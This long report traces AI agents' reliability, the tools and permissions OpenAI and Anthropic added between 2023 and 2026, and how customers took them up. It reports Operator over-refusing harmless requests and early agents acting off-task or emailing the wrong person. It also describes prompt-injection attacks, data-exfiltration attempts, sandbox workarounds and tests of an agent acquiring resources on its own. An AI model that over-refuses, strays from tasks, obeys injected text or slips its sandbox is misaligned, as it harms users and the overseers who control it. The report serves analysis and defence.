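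Data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, provide some evidence of this pattern. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's "time horizon", the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which a system succeeds half the time. The horizons for an 80 percent success rate were four to six times shorter. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that the results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25 percent chance of completing a two-hour task.

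A constant failure rate also implies that the horizon for 99 percent success is about one seventieth of the horizon for 50 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, so a buyer who needed 99 percent reliability could have trusted it only with tasks of up to about 50 seconds. Horizons have since grown a great deal, but a buyer who looks only at the 50 percent figure will still greatly overestimate what an agent can do unchecked.

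Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the chance of failure falls as the task proceeds. Hamilton's formula for the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ),

where λ sets the overall scale and k is about 0.6 for AI agents. A constant failure rate would mean k = 1. Agents then do better on very long tasks than the constant rate predicts, but worse on short ones, and the 99 percent horizon shrinks to roughly a thousandth of the 50 percent horizon. METR's own formula fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times longer than Hamilton's. The data can't settle which is right, so firms that need very high reliability have little to go on.

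The falling failure rate may only reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such differences can produce the same curve even when the failure rate within every task is constant or rising. Zhao also ran four experiments in which two openly available models were asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. The models were less accurate on the same opening steps when asked for more steps, and much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. A firm that measures its error rate on short jobs may therefore underestimate the rate on long ones.

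### Recovery and checkpoints

The 37 percent figure assumes that every mistake ruins the task. If the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the agent completes about 90 percent of its 100-step tasks. A coding agent can catch and repair mistakes by running tests after each change and fixing what fails. METR's researchers read samples of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4.

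An agent can't recover from a mistake if nothing reveals it, and METR's researchers found that agents still struggled in settings without clear feedback. It also can't recover from an action it can't undo, such as emailing the wrong client. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) cites research in which a model was more likely to make errors when earlier ones remained in the text it was working from.

Checkpoints limit how far a mistake can spread. Suppose the travel company divides a 100-step job into ten blocks of ten and has a person check each one. The agent gets a block right about 90 percent of the time. If the checker spots every bad block and the agent can redo it, the job takes about 111 steps and 11 checks on average. Checking only at the end and starting over after each failure would take about 273 steps.

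These savings depend on how well the checker spots bad blocks. If the checker notices only half of them, the company has about a 60 percent chance of a correct result. Checkpoints also help little if a mistake becomes visible only several blocks later, or if the agent takes an irreversible action within a block. An irreversible action has to be checked beforehand.

Failure can be expensive even when it does no damage. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long computing tasks, between 83 and 99 percent of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved one. A person who checked occasionally and stopped hopeless runs could save far more than the checks cost.

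Recovery also takes computing power, and how much depends on the model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes software that guides agents through rounds of work and repair. On 17 game tasks, the software raised the average number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) used by Qwen 3.7-Plus from 10.7 million to 34.3 million, but lowered the number used by Anthropic's Opus. Using more tokens doesn't always make an agent much more reliable. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long office tasks on a computer, Opus 4.8 used about 50% more tokens than Opus 4.7 but completed only about two percentage points more of the tasks.

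Whether agents are getting more expensive relative to people is disputed. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated from one of METR's charts that agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work at their most economical task lengths, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour of human work near the longest tasks it could manage. Ord cautions that the OpenAI prices were estimates. His method also probably overstates the cost of long tasks, because it divides a budget large enough for the most expensive tasks by the length of a more typical one. The AI is clearly cheap for short tasks, so a person's check can easily be the largest part of their cost, while a few checks add almost nothing to the cost of a run that already takes hundreds of dollars.

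### How much work added software could speed up

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, was an early attempt to estimate how many tasks language models could speed up. It used a US government-sponsored database of 19,265 tasks across about a thousand occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task without lowering the quality. They judged that a model alone could do this for about 15 percent of tasks. With software built on top of the model, the share was 47 percent according to the human raters and 56 percent according to GPT-4.

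The threefold increase suggests that a model connected to other software can be worth more than the model alone, but it doesn't show that the model should act without approval. An employee who used to spend ten minutes changing a booking and now spends five checking the AI's version would meet the threshold. So would a lawyer whose software finds relevant cases faster but only advises.

The raters were also judging software that developers could build, much of which did not yet exist. They knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, which Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the ratings. Higher-paid occupations were generally more exposed, but the measure doesn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, so it doesn't show whether these workers would gain or lose.

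### Who gains when AI does the work itself

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) addresses that question with a model of a whole economy. Each person has a knowledge level z, the share of problems they can solve alone. Workers who get stuck ask an expert, and each question takes a fraction h of the expert's time, so one expert can support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers with knowledge z. Firms can also rent AI agents that all have the same knowledge level. Autonomous agents can do the work or answer questions, while non-autonomous agents can only answer questions.

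Suppose the AI can solve 60 percent of problems and refers the rest to an expert, and each question takes half the time the expert has for one job. An expert who can solve 90 percent of problems can support 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5 autonomous agents, and together they produce 4.5 units of output. Renting the agents costs 0.6 units each, or 3 in total, which leaves 1.5 for the expert. Working alone, the expert would produce only 0.9. This kind of team is impossible if the AI can only give advice.

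Ide and Talamàs prove that total output is higher with autonomous AI. The gains and losses fall on different people, however:

| | AI that only advises | AI that can also do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | Lower | Higher |
| Least knowledgeable people | Gain, if the AI is good enough to be useful | Gain less, or lose if the AI is weak |
| Most knowledgeable people | May gain or lose | Gain |
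| Owners of computing power | Earn no rent | Earn rent on every agent |

The least knowledgeable people do better with an AI system that only gives advice, because it helps them with hard problems and doesn't compete for their jobs. The most knowledgeable prefer autonomous agents, which take over routine work and leave them to handle the exceptions.

These results support the premise that AI can be worth more when it acts, but they leave out much of the case for checking it. An agent that fails in this economy produces nothing and does no damage, so L is zero. "Autonomous" here means only that the AI can take on a job itself. Experts still help the agents when they get stuck, so the agents are closer to ones that ask for help than to ones that nobody supervises.

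The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to commercial pressure. Ide and Talamàs assume that there is more computing power than people can use for advice. When AI can only advise, some computing power therefore sits idle, and competition drives the price of computing power to zero. When AI can work by itself, all computing power can be put to productive use, and its owners can charge for it. In practice, companies do sell AI advice at a profit, and a shortage of computing power would raise the price of that advice too. But a company that rents out AI can sell only as much advice as people have time to use, and autonomy removes that limit.

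## The tools added to chatbots from 2023 to 2025 and the limits they came with

The argument's second premise is that developers can add tools and permissions quickly and cheaply after release. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models browsers, code interpreters, links to other companies' services and control of ordinary software, usually with limits at first. The table lists the main launches. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose, with "actions" that connect them to outside services. Operator was OpenAI's first agent for using websites, and Atlas was its web browser. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, is an agent for long office tasks.

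| Feature | Model behind it | Model already released? | Limit at launch | When the limit eased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | ChatGPT's models at the time | Apparently | Waiting list | May 2023, for Plus subscribers |
| ChatGPT's browser, March 2023 | ChatGPT's models at the time | Apparently | Could fetch pages but not submit forms | January 2025 in Operator, July 2025 in ChatGPT |
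| Code Interpreter, March 2023 | ChatGPT's models at the time | Apparently | No internet access | June 2025 in Codex, 2026 in ChatGPT Work |
| Function calling, June 2023 | New versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | No | Developers had to run every tool themselves | By March 2026, for tools that OpenAI hosts |
| Custom GPTs with actions, November 2023 | GPT-4 | Yes | Worked only in reply to a user | April 2026, in workspace agents |
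| Claude's computer use, October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Beta for developers | August 2025, in Claude for Chrome |
| MCP, November 2024 | Any model an application uses | Yes | Left to each application | Varies |
| Operator, January 2025 | Computer-Using Agent, built on GPT-4o | No | Small preview group, no banking | July 2025, still without bank transfers |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | Research preview | May 2025 |
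| Codex, May 2025 | codex-1, a version of o3 | No | No internet access during tasks | June 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | New model related to o3 | No | Very little network access for code | 2026, in ChatGPT Work |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Existing Claude models | Yes | Pilot with 1,000 subscribers | November 2025 |
| Atlas, October 2025 | ChatGPT's existing models | Yes | Agent tasks tended to stop within minutes | July 2026, in ChatGPT Work |

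The first three entries are marked "apparently" because OpenAI's launch post doesn't name a model or mention special training. If the last column lists a different product, that product didn't have the limit, but the original feature may have kept it.

### A plugin's description in the prompt

To build a plugin, a company needed an API, an interface through which other software can use its service. It then wrote a file specifying the requests the API accepts. A second file, called a manifest, held the plugin's name, its web address, and separate descriptions for people and for the model. OpenAI's example was a to-do list app.

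When a user who has switched on a to-do list app's ChatGPT plugin types "remind me to renew my passport", the model uses the documentation in its prompt to write a request that adds the item to her list. ChatGPT then sends the request to the app's API. A company that already had an API could offer a plugin without training a model or knowing how one works.

ChatGPT receives each plugin's description as part of its instructions, so the plugin's developer writes part of the prompt. Before launch, testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send spam, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI cited these findings as one reason for giving users access gradually.

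OpenAI soon offered the same method through function calling, which let developers describe tools to the model from within their own applications, and through actions in custom GPTs, which worked much like plugins. By 2026, such assistants could also run without a user present. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes these shared agents, which keep working in the cloud, as "an evolution of GPTs". According to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs in most affected business workspaces on 11 December 2026 and is moving customers to what it again calls plugins, which combine reusable instructions with connected apps.

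### Code in a sandbox

Code Interpreter came out on the same day as plugins, 23 March 2023. If the traveller uploads a spreadsheet of past fares and asks when flights to New York are cheapest, the model writes Python to open the file. ChatGPT runs the code in a sandbox and returns the column headings, or an error message if the code fails. The model then writes code that averages the fares by month. The spreadsheet is still in memory because the session lasts as long as the conversation, up to a time limit. The traveller can then download a chart.

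The sandbox where the model ran code had temporary disk space, a firewall and a cap on computing resources. If the model wrote code that deleted every file it could reach, a user would lose the uploaded copy of her file but not the original on her computer.

*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes a broader version that OpenAI later gave developers. The model can write any command for a computer's command line, so it can run programs in other languages or start a web server. OpenAI's service runs the commands in a container, an isolated workspace on OpenAI's machines, and returns the output. The model can run several commands at once, and it sets a maximum length for each output so that long logs don't crowd out the rest of the task. When the record of a long task becomes too long for the model to read at once, the service compresses the earlier part so the task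 can continue.

Even this general-purpose tool depends on training. It works only with GPT-5.2 and later models, because OpenAI trained those to propose such commands.

### Screenshots and pixel positions

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta on 22 October 2024. Like OpenAI's later agent, the model receives screenshots and requests clicks and keystrokes. To search for flights on an airline's website, it works out where the "Search" button is in the image, perhaps 640 pixels from the left edge and 410 from the top, and requests a click there.

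Anthropic had to train its model to use a computer, and says it took a great deal of trial and error to find an approach that worked. *Developing a computer use model* describes accurate pixel counting as critical, because without it the model struggled to give mouse commands. The researchers trained the model on a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during training. They were surprised by how quickly it learned to handle other software. It would also correct itself and retry when something blocked its way.

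The first version of Claude's computer use completed far fewer tasks than people do. On OSWorld, a test of computer tasks that OpenAI later used for its own agent, Claude completed 14.9 percent using screenshots alone. The next-best system completed about 8 percent, and people generally manage 70 to 75 percent. Claude reached 22.0 percent when it could take more steps, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). Because it worked from a series of still images, it could miss a notification that appeared briefly between two of them. While Anthropic's staff were recording one demonstration, Claude accidentally stopped the recording and lost the footage. During another, it left a coding task to look through photos of Yellowstone National Park.

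Anthropic advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. With a US election two weeks away, it also monitored election-related requests and steered the model away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

OpenAI first trained the model behind Operator on examples, including demonstrations by human trainers, to teach it to read a screen and click accurately. It then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning and its ability to correct errors and adapt to surprises. Anthropic said the general change was that developers could now adapt the model to existing tools, instead of making tools to fit the model as before.

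### One protocol for many tools

Computer use avoids the need for a special connection to each website, but it is slow and error-prone. MCP makes these connections easier to build.

The protocol links an AI application, such as a chatbot or a code editor, to a "server", a program that offers one or more tools. Suppose a travel company wants its employees to be able to change bookings from whatever assistant they use. It writes one server with a tool for finding a booking and another for changing it. An employee's application connects to the server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns their names, descriptions and required inputs, which the application passes to the model. When the model calls a tool, the application sends the call to the server, which carries it out in the booking system and returns the result in a standard format. Because every call passes through the application,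 the application can request the employee's approval first or block the call.

Without a shared standard, connecting M applications to N tools could take up to M × N separate pieces of software. With a standard, each application supports the protocol once and each tool needs one server, for a total of M + N pieces. For five applications and 20 tools, that is 25 instead of 100. Adding another tool takes one new server instead of five new connections, and nobody has to retrain the models. The reduction in work is smaller in practice, since each application's developer still has to decide which servers to trust and what to let them do.

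OpenAI predicted in its plugins post that open standards of this kind would emerge, and it later adopted Anthropic's. By the time Anthropic published *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits. These figures indicate how much developers were building, but not how often people used the tools. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) refers to "dozens of published MCP servers", so the counts may also differ in what they include.

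In December 2025, Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg also support the fund. Shared ownership should reassure companies that don't want to depend on a competitor, although the largest of them had adopted MCP before the transfer. The protocol's existing maintainers continue to run it.

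Their largest revision, in July 2026, made tools cheaper to operate at scale. Previously, a company that ran a server on many machines had to send all of a session's requests to the same machine or share the session's data among all of them. Now any machine can handle any request. The revision also officially adopted a method for handling long jobs, in which the server returns a reference number and the application checks back later, even after a crash. Developers get at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed.

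The same revision tightened the login rules. Applications must now verify which login service issued a credential, which prevents attacks that exploit an application's simultaneous connections to many servers. MCP had made tools easier to connect, but this check became mandatory only 20 months after its launch, when thousands of servers were already running.

### From fetching pages to submitting forms

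A web browser normally uses a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to submit a form. OpenAI limited ChatGPT's first browser to GET requests, so it could read an airline's timetable but couldn't submit the booking form. OpenAI wrote that this reduced some risks without eliminating them. One remaining risk was that a web address can carry information. If an attacker gets the model to fetch an address that contains a user's passport number, the attacker receives the number with the request.

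The limit on POST requests applied only to the browser. Plugins could already take what OpenAI called "safe, constrained actions" when a user explicitly requested them, and the first partners included the grocery service Instacart and Zapier, which automates tasks across other apps. But each plugin accepted only the requests its maker allowed, while a browser that could send POST requests could have submitted almost any form on the web.

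OpenAI first offered general form-filling with Operator, released as a preview to a limited group on 23 January 2025, 22 months after the browser. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator was to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email. It refused banking transactions and stock trades. On email sites and others where a mistake could be serious, it paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page, a safeguard OpenAI calls Watch Mode.

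OpenAI tested the model without these safeguards on 100 tasks similar to those it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the others included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90 percent. In a separate test of 607 risky tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases where it should have.

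Prompt injection was harder to prevent. OpenAI assembled 31 attacks that had worked on earlier versions of the model. With no defences, 62 percent succeeded, and 23 percent still worked on the final model. Staff reviewing the results considered only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and a separate monitoring system caught it. Operator's caution also made it less useful. It refused 45 percent of the harmless requests in OpenAI's standard test of refusals, compared with 10 percent for GPT-4o.

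ChatGPT itself became able to fill in forms on 17 July 2025, almost 28 months after it gained a read-only browser. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) calls this "the first time users can ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web". The new agent combined Operator's browser control with a research tool and a command line, and it was open to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers. It kept most of Operator's limits, including confirmations for purchases, Watch Mode for emails and a refusal to make bank transfers. Users could also take over the browser to log in to a site and then hand it back.

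OpenAI acknowledged that the overall risk was higher than with Operator, because the agent had more tools and more people could use it. The model's test scores had not all improved either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares it with versions of Operator built on GPT-4o and on the newer o3:

| Percentage of test cases in which the model | Operator, GPT-4o | Operator, o3 | ChatGPT agent |
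|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 90.8 | 92.1 | 91.0 |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92 | 98 | 89 |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on a web page | 82 | 89 | 95 |
| Resisted attacks that told it to find private data and leak it | 58 | 75 | 67 |

The agent did better than the o3 version of Operator on one of these four tests and worse on the other three. The difference in confirmations is small, and OpenAI says the test understates the agent's rate because of flaws in its design. The agent asked for confirmation every time for purchases and other financial transactions. The prompt-injection results leave out the monitors and filters around the model. But the 89 percent score shows that a rule against bank transfers can fail when it depends on the model to refuse.

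OpenAI wrote in the system card that it might revisit several of these limits, namely Watch Mode, the restrictions on the command line and its decision to switch off ChatGPT's memory. In the launch post, it said it expected to keep adjusting how much oversight the agent needed, to make it more useful while keeping it safe.

Some limits returned with the next product, ChatGPT Work, which came out on 9 July 2026. Its browser ran on OpenAI's machines and could keep going after the user had shut down her computer. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users to keep to public websites that required no sign-in or payment, though the browser could send enquiries to businesses through public forms. This was stricter than ChatGPT agent, which had let users log in to websites a year earlier.

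On 25 August, less than seven weeks after launching Work, OpenAI dropped the ban on signing in to accounts, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The user types her password into a form that sends it straight to the browser, so the model never receives it. A separate model first checks for signs of phishing. The browser then stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or she clears its data. By default, the agent needs her approval before visiting each new site. She can instead let ChatGPT approve sites that it judges safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Under all of these settings, she must still confirm each booking and payment.

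The feature worked unevenly at first. The reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* couldn't use it at all in Safari on a Mac, and some sites' security measures blocked the login. On an iPhone, the agent signed in to two sites and collected the data the reviewer wanted. Permission from OpenAI may therefore achieve little until websites accept the agent too.

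OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, according to its Filipino release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release*. The wallet stores a customer's card and lets an assistant pay with a substitute number. Before every purchase, the customer sees the seller, items and total, and must approve the payment with her face or fingerprint. OpenAI first offered the wallet to adult Pro subscribers in the United States.

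### The sandbox without internet access

When OpenAI launched Code Interpreter in March 2023, it also kept the tool's programs off the internet. The company wrote that it believed this was "the right initial tradeoff".

Users found a partial way around the sandbox's lack of internet access. Willison (2024) described a custom GPT by Nico Ritschel that used an action to bring new Python packages into the sandbox. An action could return up to ten files, which ChatGPT saved where Code Interpreter could open them. Ritschel set up an outside service that fetched a package and split it into pieces small enough to send. Code in the sandbox still couldn't contact the internet or send anything out, but OpenAI had weakened the limit by adding a different tool.

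OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also started without internet access. According to OpenAI's *Codex system card*, each task ran in its own container, which could download software during setup but lost its connection before the agent began work. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*, dated 16 May 2025, was updated 18 days later, on 3 June, to say that users could now give the agent internet access while it worked. The update mentions no new model.

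OpenAI set fairly strict limits on Codex's internet access. Its *Agent internet access* explains that access is off by default and that users turn it on for one project environment at a time. They can restrict the agent to chosen websites, starting from a preset list of sites where programmers download software, and can block requests that send data, such as POST requests. OpenAI illustrates the danger with a user who asks Codex to fix a reported bug. The bug report contains a command that sends a description of the user's latest code change to an outside server, and Codex runs it. Either restriction would stop this command, because it uses POST and goes to a site that isn't on the preset list. Willison thought the approach looked sensible.

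ChatGPT agent, launched six weeks later, had much less freedom. Its command line could only use GET requests to download images or certain data sets, such as official government statistics.

The original sandbox changed without much notice. In January 2026, *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026) reported that ChatGPT could now run ten more programming languages, download files from the web, and install packages relayed through an OpenAI server. Willison could find no documentation for these features, but they worked even in a free account. Code in the sandbox still couldn't make its own network requests.

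Willison tested whether an attacker could use the download tool to steal data by hiding it in a web address. The tool rejected any address that hadn't already appeared in the conversation. He got a different tool to accept a short made-up address, but a filter blocked a longer one containing his earlier messages. He concluded that the design was probably safe, but wondered whether it would withstand a professional attacker.

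Developers got controlled network access in March 2026 with the containers that Xu and colleagues describe. Every outgoing request passes through a separate program that checks it against a list of permitted sites. Passwords stay outside the container. The model sees only placeholders, which the program replaces with the real passwords in requests to approved sites. An attacker who took control of the model could not get a password just by making the model print it, but the model could still misuse any site on the list.

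ChatGPT Work, which cost at least $20 a month, let ordinary subscribers do more. According to the summary of Willison's late August tests in news.baeke.info (2026), code run in Work could access the internet, copy projects from GitHub and install the software they needed. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the sandbox still blocked outgoing connections, and the ability to install packages seemed to have disappeared again.

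Code Interpreter had thus kept its limit for more than three years, but in June 2025 OpenAI began loosening the restriction in another product, which paying customers could use instead. What OpenAI lets its models' code do in any of its products is more relevant to the possible harm than the limits on Code Interpreter alone. The new access came with defences that hadn't existed in 2023, so the company replaced a simple limit there with more complicated ones that customers can configure.

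### Existing models and specially trained ones

Some of these launches added tools to an existing model, while others involved new training. Plugins, custom GPT actions and MCP most clearly belong to the first group. A company writes a description of a tool and a connection to it, and a model that customers already use can call the tool the same day. Claude for Chrome and Atlas also brought existing models into the browser. Operator, Codex and ChatGPT agent each launched with a model that OpenAI had trained for the purpose, and Anthropic trained Claude to count pixels before it could offer computer use.

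Function calling belongs partly in both groups. OpenAI trained new versions of its models to recognise when to call a function and to write the request correctly. Developers could then add their own functions without further training. The shell tool and computer use also require expensive training at first, but a model that can operate one website can try thousands of others at almost no extra cost to its developer.

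The second premise therefore holds better for later tools of a given kind than for the first. It also holds for permissions. The clearest example is Codex, whose internet restriction OpenAI removed after 18 days. But 22 months passed between ChatGPT's read-only browser and Operator, which is evidence against a stronger version of the premise, that developers can add any power within weeks. A developer could presumably have written the software to submit a form much sooner, so the delay probably came from training and caution, though it is unclear how much came from each.

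Time limits changed in a similar way. Ars Technica recalled in *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) that agent tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes. OpenAI promised in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) that ChatGPT Work could stay with a project for hours. ChatGPT Work came with a new model, GPT-5.6, and Codex's software, so the longer running time can't be credited to a change in permissions alone.

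Anthropic has argued that even computer use, for which the model was specially trained, is mainly a way of "lowering the barrier" to abilities the model already has, not a major increase in them. The model could already plan a trip or understand a spreadsheet, and computer use let it apply those abilities in ordinary software. Its quick progress from a calculator and a text editor to other programs supports this view.

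OpenAI's tests of Operator suggest that being able to see and click on a screen gave the model access to a new kind of task without making it more capable overall. The company measured how well Operator could acquire resources without help, a skill that would matter if an AI system ever escaped human control. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10 percent of attempts, compared with 86 percent for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. The task suits text commands, but Operator had to work through the screen and often misread long strings of random characters. It did better at registering with a cloud provider and starting a powerful rented computer, succeeding in 60 percent of attempts, or 80 percent with more detailed instructions. OpenAI lists no GPT-4o score for that task.

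Making a model's existing skills easier to use can matter as much for safety as adding new ones, since a model that knows how to commit fraud does more harm once it can fill in forms. With this in mind, Anthropic thought it better to introduce computer use with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had assessed as not needing the stronger safeguards reserved for models with catastrophic risks, than to add it first to a more dangerous model. This let the company find and fix problems while the stakes were low. But customers come to rely on the feature, and later models are likely to have it from launch. Anthropic acknowledged that computer use might worsen the risks from such models.

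## Whether customers used and paid for AI agents

The first premise is that a system that acts is worth more to its buyer than one that only advises. If this is true, customers should use agents, keep using them and pay for them. Most ChatGPT subscribers ignored the first general-purpose agent OpenAI gave them. But programmers took up coding agents in large numbers and spent billions of dollars on them, and in 2026 people in other office jobs began to use agents too.

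### Plugins and ChatGPT agent

Plugins were struggling within three months of their launch. In June 2023, Willison (2023) noted that a blog post, since unpublished, had quoted Sam Altman as saying that plugins had not yet shown product-market fit, the point at which a product clearly meets a demand. Willison himself used ChatGPT's browser and Code Interpreter every day, but he had not kept using any plugin from an outside company. He liked an explanation from the writer Matt Rickard, who thought a chat window was the wrong way to use plugins because people who know which flight they want can book it on the airline's website in a few clicks, while those who don't will struggle to steer the model towards a suitable one.

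OpenAI closed plugins in 2024, after custom GPTs had replaced them. The two tools Willison kept using mostly fetched information and ran calculations. His experience suggests that tools were already valuable for improving advice when few people wanted them for transactions, though he is only one user and an unusually technical one.

ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, was a better test because it could use almost any website. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the project, reported that the agent peaked around its launch at four million paying users a week, about 11 percent of ChatGPT's 35 million, and had fewer than one million a few months later. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from selling agents, to $1.4 billion.

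OpenAI had wanted 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. ChatGPT then had about 680 million weekly users, most of whom paid nothing, and only 0.6 percent of all weekly users used the agent at its peak. If the company meant paying users, the agent met the target at launch and then fell far below it. The decline is stronger evidence against the premise than the missed target, because these subscribers had already paid for the feature and at least three-quarters of those who used it at the peak had stopped within months.

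The same person told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some subscribers didn't know the agent existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. Low awareness can explain why few people tried the agent, and slowness and errors can explain why those who tried it left. A better model might fix those faults. Only people's uncertainty about what to do with the agent counts directly against the idea that they want AI to act for them.

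OpenAI then turned to specialised agents such as Shopping Research, which searches for products and recommends some but leaves the purchase to the customer. The Decoder explains that users understand what these agents are for, and that they are more reliable because each has less to do. OpenAI's move from a product that could buy things to an advisory one is strong evidence that acting added little value for shoppers in 2025. The company hasn't given up on purchases, and launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026.

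OpenAI also began retiring its browser, Atlas, in July 2026, nine months after its launch, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. This is weaker evidence of failure, because on the same day OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, which could also use a browser.

### Codex, ChatGPT Work and Claude Code

The figures for the more successful products are hard to compare because they count different things.

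| Product | Latest figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | More than 5 million, June 2026 | People who used it in a week | How many of them paid |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | About 20 million, August 2026 | People who used either in a week | The split between the two, and how many paid |
| Claude Code | More than $14 billion, June 2026 | A year's revenue at that month's pace | How many people used it |
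| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work | Faster growth than Claude Code at the same age | Adoption, by Anthropic's own measure | The number of users and the revenue |
| MCP in ChatGPT | 98 times the January level, August 2026 | Tool calls | How many people made them, and the number in January |

OpenAI's Codex had only about 600,000 weekly users at the beginning of 2026, according to *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Windows users had trouble with it, and developers thought Claude was better at understanding large programs. From February, OpenAI released better models and a desktop app in which one person could manage several agents. Codex had passed five million weekly users by early June.

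After ChatGPT Work came out on 9 July, OpenAI began publishing one user total for it and Codex. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) put the total at 10 million by 21 July. In late August the head of Codex announced 20 million, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). CNBC had obtained internal OpenAI data with about the same combined total. The rise from five million to 20 million in less than three months therefore includes both Codex's growth and the addition of ChatGPT Work. Some of the new users may be ChatGPT customers who tried an agent once because a new button had appeared in the app.

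字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reset everyone's usage allowance at six million users, and again at seven and eight million. At six million, it also suspended the limit on how much subscribers could do in five hours. People will try many things that cost them nothing extra, so use during such promotions is weaker evidence of value than use they pay for by the task.

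The new products also reached only a small share of ChatGPT's audience. Twenty million is about 3 percent of the 680 million people who used ChatGPT each week in mid-2025, so even this success would have been far below the 10 percent that OpenAI apparently wanted ChatGPT agent to reach.

Anthropic publishes revenue for Claude Code more readily than user numbers. The usual measure is a run rate, which projects revenue from a recent period over a year. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code "the biggest catalyst" of the company's growth and said its run rate had passed $2.5 billion in February 2026. The August article on Huxiu gives run rates of more than $6 billion for the end of March, $10 billion for the end of April and $14 billion for June. The June figure means that customers were spending about $1.2 billion a month.

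Claude Code's growth had slowed by the summer. The tracking firm TickerTrends estimated that it grew 5.2 percent in the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 20.8 percent for Codex. The Huxiu article suggests that Claude Code had already won over most of the developers who were easy to convert.

Anthropic's total revenue is much larger than Claude Code's. The company's run rate topped $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and reached about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If Claude Code's run rate averaged $10 billion to $11 billion from April to June, it brought in a little over $2.5 billion of Anthropic's $11.6 billion revenue that quarter, or between a fifth and a quarter. Most of the rest came from selling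 access to the models themselves. Other companies use that access to build both agents and chatbots, so Anthropic's revenue from agents is probably well above Claude Code's share, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

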